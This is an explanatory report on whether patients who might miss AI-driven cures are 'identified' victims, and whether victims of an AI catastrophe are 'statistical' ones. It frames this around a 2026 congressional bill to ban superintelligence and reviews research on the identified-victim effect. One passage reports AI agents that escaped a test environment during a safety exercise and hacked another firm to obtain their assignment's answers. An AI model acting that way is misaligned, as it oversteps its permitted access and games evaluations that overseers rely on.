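# Identified patients and statistical catastrophe victims in judging restrictions on general AI

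## What are identified and statistical victims, and why does the difference come up over AI?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. The bill would permanently ban any AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks and pause work on the most powerful systems short of that. Such a law may hurt people who are ill now if more capable AI would have found them a cure, while rejecting it may hurt people nobody can identify if such AI escapes human control. Economists and philosophers had terms for this kind of contrast long before anyone applied them to AI. An *identified victim* is a particular person known, at the time of a decision, to be the one it will harm or help. A *statistical victim* is a person the decision will harm or help,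 but whose identity nobody knows then.

### What the bill would ban and pause

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3 and released the text on September 23. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's short summary released with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Only the earlier wording would cover a system that was as good as a competent professional at most desk work but better at none of it.

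The pause uses a different test and would cover systems whose training takes at least 10^25 computing operations (ten trillion trillion additions, multiplications and the like). It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so it has no fixed end date. After that, Stan reports, developers and sellers of such systems would need a charter from the department. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

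Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill mentions no exemption for medical uses or for *narrow AI*, which is AI built for one kind of task, such as predicting the structure of a protein or reading a mammogram. Most narrow medical tools would not need one. A mammogram reader cannot beat people in most domains, so the pause would apply to it only if its training had taken 10^25 operations. Tools for designing drugs are a harder case, because software that is good at inventing helpful molecules may also be good at inventing harmful ones. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons. The press reports do not make clear how strict this ban would be, since the same list includes a system's capacity to modify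 itself, which Stan describes as a warning sign.

The remaining case is a general system used for medical research. The sponsors' summary mentions no exception for such a system, and the argument over patients is about this case.

The bill is not law and is unlikely to become law soon. It had no number yet when its text came out. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders was still asking for it after the November midterm elections. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports a Senate floor speech in which he said he hoped to work with colleagues on legislation that "pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence".

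In this report, *general AI* means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, including superintelligence. A *restriction* is a law or agreement that bans, pauses or slows the development of general AI, so the Act contains two restrictions, one permanent and one temporary. A *catastrophe* is an event caused by AI that kills a large part of humanity or all of it. Some of the harms Sanders fears do not meet this definition. Roll Call mentions a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. Even a bioweapon that killed tens of millions of people, which the sponsors also warn of, would not qualify, because it would kill about one percent of humanity at most.

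### Two charges

Opponents of a restriction can accuse its supporters of letting sick people die. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, made a mild form of this accusation on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, said in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable AI "could accelerate medical breakthroughs", while "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". Castro did not mention patients, but opponents can extend his argument to them. If a law delays a cure by five years, some people with the disease will die in that time, and the law is partly responsible for their deaths.

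The strength of this charge depends on the restriction. A pause would harm patients who cannot wait for it to end. A permanent ban would also harm everyone who would ever have benefited from a cure that only superintelligence could find, if such cures exist. Neither would hold back treatments that narrow AI or people would have found just as fast. Roll Call reports that Casar welcomed the prospect of "medical breakthroughs" from AI and said the bill would not pause all AI systems, which suggests that he expects much of the benefit to survive the law.

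Supporters of a restriction in turn charge that anyone who votes it down exposes the whole population to a catastrophe. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors argue that AI companies are already losing control of what they build. They cite an episode in July 2026, also recounted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents got out of their test environment during a safety exercise and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment. One can find this worrying without thinking it was close to a catastrophe. Some people in the industry go much further than the sponsors. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the present path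 the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was less certain about the outcome but still backed the bill, saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that this is not a game to play.

Each side says that the other's choice will lead to deaths. It is easy to imagine a patient in a hospital bed waiting for a drug, but harder to imagine the victims of a catastrophe that may never happen, because they are either everybody or nobody.

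### Schelling's girl and the hospital tax

The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between an individual life and a statistical life in his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) reprints a widely quoted passage from the essay. In Schelling's example, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and strangers swamp the post office with nickels and dimes to save her. But if people hear that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate, with a "barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", Schelling wrote that "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

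The operation would extend the girl's life by some months at most, without curing her. Even a barely perceptible rise in deaths can be large, since a rise of a tenth of one percent in a state where 50,000 people die every year is 50 more deaths. Measured in lives and years, the tax probably does far more good than the operation, yet people send their money to the girl.

We can't learn from the story why they do so, because the two appeals differ in many ways at once. The girl is a single child who will certainly die without help, whereas the hospital patients are many, their ages are unknown, and each resident of Massachusetts faces only a slightly larger chance of dying. People are asked to give money to the girl but to pay a tax for the hospital. We also know the color of her hair, though not her name. Schelling was making a point about public spending and had no need to separate these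 differences. Anyone who applies his point to AI does need to, because people use "identified" to mean at least four different things.

### Four things that "identified" can mean

"Identified" often just means that somebody has the person's name. A district vaccination register names every child in the district, but nobody can tell from it which of them would have caught measles without the vaccine. Opponents of a restriction could likewise print the names of a million people with cancer without knowing which of them general AI would have saved.

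A second meaning is that it is already settled who the victim is, even if no one knows yet. Suppose surgeons have used a batch of 200 bags of blood, and the hospital then learns that one was contaminated. One patient is infected, and a test next week will show which one. On Schelling's usage, as Żuradzki reports it, this patient is still a statistical victim, because a victim is identified only if the decision-maker knows who they are when deciding. But the case feels different from one in which the contaminated bag is still in the refrigerator and who will receive it is still a matter of chance.

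Żuradzki uses an invented case to distinguish several ways of not knowing who a victim is. Five women are in danger. If you do nothing, Alice and one of the other four will die. You can save Alice or whichever of the four would have died, but not both. If you save Alice, you will find out afterwards who the other victim was. If you choose the other rescue, Alice dies, the other four survive, and you may never learn which of them you saved. There may be a particular woman who would have died, but your instruments are too crude for anyone to identify her. Or the process that would have killed her may have been open until the end, in which case there is, in Żuradzki's phrase, "no fact of the matter" about whom you saved. Żuradzki keeps the word "statistical" for this last kind of person. Vaccination is the medical example. After a campaign in a large population, some people are alive who would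 otherwise have died, and it is reasonable to suppose that there is no fact about which people they are.

This usage is stricter than the ordinary one, which is good enough for most purposes. But the strict version matters when interpreting the psychological research, because as of 2018 Żuradzki knew of no experiment that had distinguished between these ways of not knowing.

People also call a victim identified when they mean that the risk is concentrated. *Concentrated risk* is a large chance of harm to a few people, rather than a small chance to many. Suppose ten patients with a rare heart condition each have a one in two chance of dying this year without a new device, and a million users of a common painkiller each have a one in 200,000 chance of a fatal bleed. We would expect five deaths in each group. Nobody knows who will die in either group, so all ten deaths are statistical, yet most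 people will see the heart patients as much closer to being identified. That view has some merit, because if each heart patient's chance of dying rose to certainty, we would know exactly who would die.

The painkiller deaths would happen one at a time, independently of each other. A catastrophe is a *correlated risk*, which strikes either everyone exposed to it together or no one. A risk shared by everyone in this way can still be large for each person.

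Finally, a victim may be vividly described. A hospital's fundraising letter includes a photograph of Maria, who is seven, has leukemia and wants to be a vet. Maria may be a composite of several patients, or may have recovered years ago, in which case the donation will go to children the reader knows nothing about. The description affects the reader either way. A patient can also be identified without being vividly described. A donor may know nothing about the face or story of a patient whom the staff know only as number 212, but that patient is fully identified if a particular person is known to be the one who will die tonight without a transfusion.

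The word is best kept for that sense alone. A name, a photograph or a high chance of death may make people care more about a victim, but these are separate influences, and each can be present without the others.

### What people do and what they ought to do

Żuradzki divides the preference for identified people into a greater readiness to help them and a greater reluctance to harm them. The economist and philosopher John Broome observed the second form in 1978 when discussing large public works. A government may approve a construction project on which some worker is nearly certain to die, but the objections would be much stronger if it knew beforehand which worker. Both forms bear on a restriction on general AI, since the restriction may withhold help from the sick, and continued development may harm everybody else. According to Żuradzki, there is less evidence for the reluctance to harm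 than for the readiness to help.

For more than twenty years, psychologists have been testing the *identified-victim effect*, the reported tendency to help an identified victim more than statistical victims in equal need. If the effect is strong, identified patients may be getting more weight in the argument over AI than their number justifies. If it is weak, or if it comes from photographs and stories, that worry needs to be restated.

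The experiments cannot settle what people ought to do. That question was at the center of an earlier dispute about how to divide a limited budget for AIDS in Africa between treating the sick and preventing new infections. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that a statistical life is worth as much as an identified one, so prevention should take priority where it saves more people. Others replied that it would be unfair to pass over people who are already ill, even if treating them meant saving fewer lives overall. The philosopher Johann Frick argued that one reason it would be unfair is that these people are identified.

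## Are the patients really identified and the catastrophe victims really statistical?

The AIDS patients whom Brock, Wikler and Frick argued about needed drugs that already existed. If a clinic lost its budget for treatment, its staff could name the patients who would go without. Nobody can do this for a restriction on general AI, because the cures it might delay do not exist yet. People who describe the AI dispute as identified patients against statistical catastrophe victims may be wrong about both groups.

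### Whom would a delayed cure fail?

Suppose 1,000 people have a fatal disease with a median survival of two years, so half of any group of patients die within two years. For simplicity, assume that a living patient's chance of dying is the same every month, that nothing else kills patients, and that new cases replace those who die, keeping the number of patients at 1,000. Without a restriction, general AI leads to a cure exactly three years from now, and every living patient gets it immediately. With a restriction, the cure comes in year 8.

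A steady death rate that halves a group in two years is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.347 a year, so the disease kills about 347 people a year. Only 293 of them are among today's 1,000 patients in the first year, and the rest are people who fall ill and die within that year. The restriction adds a five-year delay, which causes about 5 × 347, or roughly 1,730, deaths.

Only 291 of those 1,730 people, or 17 percent, are ill today. Of today's 1,000 patients, 1,000 × (½)^(*t*/2) are still alive after *t* years, which gives 354 in year 3 and 63 in year 8. So 646 die before a cure arrives on either schedule, 63 live long enough to get it on either schedule, and the remaining 291 die because of the delay.

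The other 1,440 or so are not patients yet. A few may have an undetected tumor, but most are healthy and do not know they will get this disease. An advocate who says that a restriction would kill people who are sick now is right about roughly one death in six.

The share changes a good deal with the disease and the dates:

| Median survival | Cure without / with a restriction | Deaths from the delay | Of these, ill today |
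|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | year 3 / year 8 | 1,730 | 290 (17%) |
| 2 years | today / year 5 | 1,730 | 820 (48%) |
| 2 years | year 8 / year 13 | 1,730 | 50 (3%) |
| 10 years | year 3 / year 8 | 350 | 240 (69%) |

With a disease that kills this fast, today's patients are a minority of the victims even if the cure would otherwise be ready today. They can be the majority if the disease is slower, because most of them will still be alive when the cure comes. A permanent ban would make their share smaller. It could kill at most 354 of today's patients, since no more than that are alive in year 3, but 347 people a year would keep dying until somebody found the cure by other means. If that took another fifty years, today's patients would be 2 percent of the dead.

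Even the 291 are not identified victims, since nobody could tell in advance which of the 1,000 patients will live past year 3 and die before year 8. Each patient has a 29 percent chance of being one of them.

Whether anyone could later identify the patients whose lives depended on the vote depends on its outcome, much as in Żuradzki's case of Alice and the four other women. If the restriction passes, these patients are the people who die of the disease between year 3 and year 8, and anyone who somehow knew that the cure would have come in year 3 could list them by name. If the restriction fails, the cure saves 354 of today's patients, of whom 291 would have died before year 8 under the restriction and 63 would have lived until then. Nobody will ever know who belongs to which group, and there may be no fact about it, as with the people a vaccination campaign saves.

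Better tests could identify some of the victims in advance. In another of Żuradzki's cases, a vaccine fails in the roughly 1,000 children out of a million who carry a rare gene, and nobody has tested for the gene. Which children will die is already settled, and a test would make them identified victims. Doctors can't predict the year of each patient's death for most fatal diseases, but if they could, they could pick out the 291 in the same way.

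### Would general AI bring the cure at all?

So far the example has assumed that the cure is certain to come in year 3 if nobody interferes. That assumption is generous, and two well-informed people disagree about how generous.

Emilia Javorsky is a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Her *AI vs Cancer* (2026) describes where AI already speeds up cancer research and where the promises exceed the evidence. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the large technology companies, she argued that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds back cancer treatment. By some estimates, she said, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet the number of new treatments approved has stayed flat. There are more scientists than lab benches.

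In her view, the shortages are elsewhere. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, worked because scientists around the world had spent decades filling a public database with protein sequences and their structures. Cancer has no such database, and the United States does not even have a shared national store of the genetic data and scans that clinics already collect. More than 90 percent of the treatments that work in mice fail in people. Most trials for cancer or Alzheimer's disease have to follow patients for five or six years, and more computing power will not shorten the wait or produce more volunteers. Drugs that work also do not always reach the people who need them. Companies have dropped promising antibiotics because doctors would use them sparingly and the sales would not pay for the approval process.

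Javorsky's point about funding is weaker. She compares the $7.2 billion annual budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main public funder of cancer research in the United States, with the more than $540 billion that companies are expected to spend in 2026 on building superintelligence and its infrastructure. But a law that stopped companies from spending money on data centers would not send that money to cancer laboratories, and the comparison matters for the patient in the example only if a restriction would move some of it there.

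Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, makes the most detailed case on the other side. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he accepts most of the obstacles Javorsky lists. He names data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of living things as the main limits, and says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But he thinks people are wrong to picture AI as a tool for analyzing data that somebody else has collected. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that could collect the missing data itself by designing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants, and inventing new ways to measure things.

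Amodei bases his argument for a large speedup on the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He guesses from this that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

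This reply to Javorsky is stronger than it may look, because if progress depends on a few exceptional ideas, ordinary papers could double medical knowledge every 73 days and still produce few new drugs. But we remember the CRISPR story because an overlooked finding turned out to be useful, and we forget the thousands of others that smart people could have pursued for 25 years without result. We therefore can't infer from CRISPR how often more intelligence would have helped. Amodei presents the tenfold figure as a guess.

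Amodei and Javorsky disagree most directly about trials. Amodei says that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes huge studies to detect the benefit. He says a drug that works very well gets through much faster, as the COVID vaccines did in nine months, and he thinks a drug could go from start to finish in about a year. Javorsky replies that COVID was an easy case, because people show symptoms 7 to 10 days after exposure, which makes trials quick, and scientists had already worked on the underlying technology for over a decade. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) reports a similar objection from Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development. She points out that a trial measuring whether patients are still in remission after five years has to run for five years, however good the drug is.

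Each of them is right about different diseases. Suppose a disease has a median survival of two years, and 100 patients get a true cure while another 100 get ordinary care. After six months, about 16 of the patients in ordinary care will have died and none of the cured patients will have, which is far too big a difference to be luck. That would be enough to start treating people, though it would not prove that the disease never returns. With a median survival of ten years, the same 16 deaths take two and a half years to appear. This is bad for patients, because the slow diseases, whose present sufferers could wait longest for a cure, also have slow trials.

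Trials and missing data can lower the chance that general AI finds a cure and delay any cure it does find. Suppose they add five years to both schedules, moving the cure from year 3 to year 8 without a restriction and from year 8 to year 13 with one. The delay caused by the restriction still kills 1,730 people, but only about 50 of them are ill today. Year 3 is early even on Amodei's timetable, because his 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists.

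The record so far doesn't settle much. According to Transformer, no drug labelled as discovered by AI had reached the market by August 2026, and Amodei wrote that month that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises". But a drug designed by an AI system in 2023 would normally still be in trials, so both Amodei and Javorsky would expect none to be on the market yet.

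How much patients would lose from a restriction on general AI also depends on what narrow AI can do for them. Javorsky is enthusiastic about AI that predicts whether a drug will be toxic, designs molecules or finds the edge of a tumor during surgery, and says startups and universities are building these tools, not the companies racing to superintelligence. If she is right, a restriction that left such tools alone might barely delay the cure. But narrow tools are no substitute for a system that can do a biologist's whole job if Amodei is right.

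Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that general AI would bring the cure in year 3, and that otherwise the cure comes in year 8 with or without a restriction. Each of today's patients then has about a 6 percent chance (20 percent of 29 percent) of dying because of the restriction. That is a serious risk, and a patient has good reason to resent it, but it is far smaller than the risk to Schelling's girl, who was certain to die without the operation.

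### Who would die in a catastrophe?

A catastrophe could kill part of humanity or everyone alive, and killing everyone would also prevent all later generations from being born. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) uses a thought experiment to separate these losses. One world has 11 billion people and another has 10 billion, and the same disaster kills 10 billion people in each. A billion people survive in the larger world, but humanity is extinct in the smaller one.

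In the world with no survivors, a complete register of the population drawn up the day before would list every victim. The same would be true in our world if AI killed everyone. The victims would include the patients waiting for a cure, their doctors, Senator Sanders and the staff of OpenAI. The list would change a little with the date, since around 60 million people die in an ordinary year and more than that are born. But if the catastrophe came ten years from now, more than nine in ten of the people alive today would still be alive.

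Whether these people are identified victims depends on whether we must know that the harm will occur. If we must, neither group is identified, because the catastrophe may never happen and neither may the cure. If we ask only who would be harmed if the feared event took place, the victims of extinction are identified and the patients are not, because even someone who knew the date of the cure could not pick out the 291. Neither standard makes the patients identified and the victims of extinction statistical.

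The usual description does fit a catastrophe with survivors. If an engineered virus killed half of humanity, nobody could say today which half. People whose immune systems are weak from cancer treatment would probably do worse than average, which would again put many of the patients among those at greatest risk. But whether any particular person died would still be a matter of chance. That chance need not be small, and in Kellis and Torres's larger world it is ten in eleven.

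### Harms that come all at once

Deaths in a catastrophe are also bunched together, unlike most statistical deaths. With the painkiller in the earlier example, we can expect about five deaths among the million users, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 percent. The risks would be correlated if the painkiller itself were harmless but there were a one in 200,000 chance that a mistake at the factory had poisoned the entire supply. Each user would run the same risk as before, and the average number of deaths would still be five, but either nobody would die, which is almost certain, or all million users would.

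Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a philanthropist named Arthur who can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. He can instead give the money to AI safety research in a country where 100 million people each face a one in a million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. His gift would halve that risk. In expectation, the research saves 50 people, 40 more than the treatment. If each person's risk were independent, about 100 people would die without the gift and about 50 with it. But the catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or no one, so Arthur can be almost sure that the research would save no one.

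Curran thinks this weakens the complaints that the 100 million could make if Arthur chose the ten. Others deny that it makes a moral difference. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute summarized a 2016 paper in which Owen Cotton-Barratt, Marc Lipsitch and Nicholas Evans call statistical lives "predictable" when we can forecast fairly accurately how many people will die, and "unpredictable" when most likely nobody will die but a rare event could kill many. They argue that society tends to take less care of the unpredictable kind, for no good ethical reason. One cause is that common methods of estimating low probabilities tend to underestimate them. Another is that people can have rational incentives to act as if the risk were smaller than it is. For example, a company gains little by preparing for the very worst disasters if a disaster would bankrupt it anyway.

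Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors also note that deaths which are unpredictable to one decision-maker may be predictable to society as a whole. A chemical plant may run for a century without an explosion, but a government that oversees ten thousand plants can expect a few. The risk of extinction can't be averaged out in this way, because there is only one humanity.

Arthur's choice differs from the dispute over a restriction in two ways. His ten patients have a treatment that exists and works, so he knows whom he would be saving. Curran's one-in-a-million risk is also far smaller than the risk that many supporters of a restriction believe in. The Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome thinks everyone's chance of dying in it is more than 50%. If he were right, the risk would still be correlated, but nobody could dismiss it as almost certain not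 to happen.

Deaths from delaying a cure are correlated in the same way. With a 20 percent chance that general AI would deliver the cure in year 3, a restriction kills about 350 people on average (20 percent of 1,730). The actual toll would be about 1,730 if AI would have brought the cure on time, and zero if there was no early cure to delay. The disease itself kills a predictable 347 people a year, but the deaths caused by a restriction are unpredictable, like those from a catastrophe.

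The same may hold across diseases. If Amodei's virtual biologist works, it should work on many diseases, so patients with leukemia, Parkinson's and heart failure would all gain or all lose from a restriction. If Javorsky is right, progress would depend more on which diseases have good data, and some patients would get a cure while others waited. The benefits would be smaller on her view, but also less of a gamble.

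The cures and the catastrophe also depend on the same kind of AI. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the level of AI that worries him is the same powerful AI he described in his earlier essay on its benefits. If nobody builds such systems in the next eight years, a restriction neither harms the patients nor protects anyone from an AI catastrophe in that time. So it is awkward to be very confident about the cures while treating the dangers as speculation, as some opponents of the Act do. Supporters who doubt the cures but fear extinction have a similar problem, though they might answer that a cure, unlike a pathogen, has to go through years of human trials.

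### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also mean that nobody is born afterwards, but it isn't obvious that the people who would have been born are victims. Kellis and Torres describe two main positions. On what they call an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of what happens to people while humanity is dying out. Being extinct harms no one on this view, because no one exists to be harmed, so a disaster that kills all of 10 billion people is no worse than one that kills 10 billion out of 11 billion. On a further-loss view, the first disaster is much worse because it also prevents every good life that would have followed. Kellis and Torres lean toward equivalence, though they think a long future for humanity would be good.

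Whichever view is right, these people are not identified, and "statistical" hardly fits them either. The painkiller's victims are real people whose names we don't know, but someone who never comes to exist will never have a name to find out.

Even without a catastrophe, a restriction would affect which people are born. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A law that changes the course of a major technology changes what jobs people take, where they live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a generation or two, perhaps nearly everyone born will be someone who would not have existed without it.

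This leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the *non-identity problem*. Imagine a girl born thirty years from now who dies of a disease that general AI would have cured by then. The restriction seems to have wronged her. But without it her parents would probably have had a different child or never met, so she would probably never have been born. If her short life was worth living, the restriction did not make her worse off. The same problem arises for catastrophe victims. A boy who is born in a world without a restriction and dies in a catastrophe at ten would probably not have been born if the restriction had passed. Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. Some accept that a choice can be wrong without being worse for anyone. Curran sets the problem aside and grants future people the same sort of claims as the living.

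The problem makes little difference to the medical side of the argument if the pause is short. Nearly all of the 1,440 people in the example who are not yet ill are already alive, unless the disease strikes small children. Under a permanent ban, most of the people who might miss out on a cure have not been born, and neither have most of the people the ban might protect.

Here is how each group fares under the four senses of "identified", with the figures for patients taken from the example:

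| Group | Do we have their names? | Is it settled who they are? | Is the risk concentrated? | Are they vividly described? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill today, killed by the delay (about 290) | We have all 1,000 patients' names, but can't pick out the 290 | Mostly not; it depends on how each case runs and when a cure comes | Yes: 29 percent each if the cure is certain, 6 percent if its chance is 20 percent | Often, though the patient in the photograph may not be one of the 290 |
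| Healthy today, killed by the delay (about 1,440) | Only as members of the general public | For a few who are ill without knowing it | No, the chance is small for each person | Rarely, but today's patients can stand in for them |
| Everyone alive, in an extinction | Yes, in principle | Yes, for any given date | No, everyone shares it, though it may be large | Rarely as victims |
| Those who die in a catastrophe with survivors | Only as members of humanity | No | Not much, though some people are frailer than others | Rarely |
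| People who never come to exist | No, there are no names to have | No, and there may be no fact about who they would have been | The question does not apply | Only in fiction |

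## Do people help identified victims more than statistical ones?

In the dispute over AI, people describe individual patients far more often than individual catastrophe victims, even though nobody can say which patients a restriction would kill. The claim that this distorts the argument relies on the identified-victim effect. Early experiments were small and found a large effect, but much larger ones since then have mostly found little or none.

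Researchers often introduce the subject with the case of Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who fell into a well in Texas in late 1987 and spent 58 hours there. Strangers sent more than $700,000, which might have saved hundreds of children if it had gone to preventive care. But according to *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997), the money reached her family in the months after the rescue, so these donors were not paying to save a life. She was also one of very few children in trouble that year who became famous. Most families who ask for money for a sick child raise far less, and a fair test of whether people help identified victims more has to count them too.

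### Saving a large share of a small group

Jenni and Loewenstein considered four explanations for the effect. We may care more about identified victims because we have seen them on the news and feel that we know them. We may also care more because they are certain to die without help, whereas the number of statistical deaths can turn out higher or lower than expected. A third possible reason is that the accident has usually already happened to them, which makes a failure to help look like somebody's fault. Finally, we may care more because a rescue saves everyone at risk, as it did for the girl in the well, who was the only person in danger.

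In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was to deal with various dangers, compared with other risks that are the government's responsibility. Another 41 saw the dangers in pairs and chose between them. One pair described two versions of a road safety program that saves 25 lives a year. In one, the 25 are all the people who die at a particular highway interchange, and in the other, they are 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Among the raters, 44 rated the interchange program higher, 13 rated the national program higher, and 29 rated the two the same. Among those who saw the programs side by side, 21 chose the interchange, 3 chose the national program, and 17 called them equally important. Many people therefore prefer the interchange program even when they can see that both save the same number of lives.

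The evidence for the other explanations was weaker. When the victim of a car crash was described as a young secretary on her way to see her parents, 8 people rated her rescue above that of an anonymous victim and 13 rated it below. Raters cared more about ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt than about an expected ten deaths, but people who compared the two directly showed no clear preference. Raters also tended to think it more important to prevent a poisoning than to treat one.

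In the second study, 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport answered similar questions. In one, rescuers had found someone alive in a parking garage that collapsed in an earthquake, and traffic on the freeway next to it might shake the wreckage. Participants said how strongly they would support closing the freeway, which carries 230,000 cars a day. Some read only that the victim was a man or a woman, some read about the victim's job and family, and some also saw a photograph. These details made no consistent difference to their support for closing the freeway.

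The share of the group that would be saved again affected people's judgments. A plan to save two pedestrians a year got a higher priority if they were two of the four people who died at an intersection than if they were two of the 1,700 who died on Pennsylvania's roads, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Jenni and Loewenstein admit a flaw in the interchange question. A program that ends all the deaths at one interchange sounds more effective than one that saves exactly 25 people out of 50,000, and some raters may have favored it for that reason. But Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found the same preference that year. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), they reported that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues later repeated two of their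 studies. Majumder, Tai and colleagues cite that replication as a reason for caution about the original finding in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024).

If people respond to the share of a group that would die, it is not clear that this helps patients in the argument over AI. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 100 percent of the people at risk, while the five-year delay in the earlier example kills 29 percent of today's patients. Advocates can also change the share by choosing how to define the group. Jenni and Loewenstein compare two diseases that kill the same number of people. In one, only a tenth of the population is susceptible and all of them die, while in the other everyone is susceptible and a tenth die. It probably makes no sense to treat the two diseases differently.

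### When the recipient is already chosen

Donors may be responding to what they learn about a victim from a name or photograph. They might favor little girls, for example, or feel sorry for the very poor. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by giving donors no information about the victim. They varied only whether someone had already picked the recipient.

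In one laboratory study, each student received ten dollars in tokens and drew a card, and half of them lost everything. Those who kept their money could share it anonymously with one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and the rest drew it immediately after deciding. The 39 students who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and the 37 who decided first gave $2.12. About the same proportion in each group gave nothing, so the difference came from the size of the gifts.

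For the second study, Small and Loewenstein paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh five dollars each to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes with poor families. The letter described four families on the waiting list. In one version the charity had already decided which of them would get the next house, and in the other it was going to decide. Neither version named the family. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had decided and $2.33 if it had not, and 70 percent gave something in the first case, compared with 57 percent in the second.

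These are the cleanest tests of identification, because a student who has drawn the number 7 knows that a particular person will get the money but nothing else about that person. But the evidence is not strong. If it made no difference whether the recipient had already been chosen, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time in the laboratory and 5 percent in the field. The laboratory figure may also be too low, because Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions of ten students to one version or the other, so one unusually generous session would count as several generous individuals. This is less of a worry because the students sat in cubicles and could not talk.

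Even if the effect is real, it would do little for the patients whom a restriction might kill, because they have not been singled out, like the family that Habitat has not yet chosen. An advocate could use the effect only by persuading people that one particular patient would die because of the law.

### One child and eight children

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, asked whether identification works as well for a group as for one person. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight. A new drug would save the child, or all eight children, if the hospital could raise 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000). The price was the same for one child as for eight, so a gift to the group did eight times as much good. The students said how much they would give, and the averages in shekels were:

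| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

For the group, the details made no significant difference. For the single child, the photograph, name and age together raised the average from 47 to 84 shekels, while the name and age without a photograph had no clear effect. Only about 31 students saw each version, and some gave far more than others, so chance could have shifted these averages a good deal. The child's age alone appeared to cut gifts almost in half, but that is almost certainly due to chance.

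A second study, with 112 students, showed a similar pattern. Students gave 53 shekels to an identified child and 36 to an unidentified one, but 30 to an identified group and 45 to an unidentified one. They also reported more distress over the identified single child than in any other condition. Kogut and Ritov concluded that the effect is largely confined to single victims and comes at least partly from distress.

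The money in both studies was imaginary. In a third study, 78 students received ten shekels each and could give any of it, or more from their own pockets, to a charity for children with cancer. Those who saw one child gave 6.4 shekels on average, and those who saw eight gave 3.2. But every child had a name and a photograph, so the study tested the effect of the number of victims and didn't test whether students would have given less to a child they knew nothing about.

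Researchers now call a preference for one victim over several the *singularity effect*. It may affect doctors too. Kogut and Ritov cite a 1990 study in which Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky found that physicians were more likely to order an extra test when thinking about an individual patient than about a group of such patients.

### Rokia, and an attempt to correct the effect

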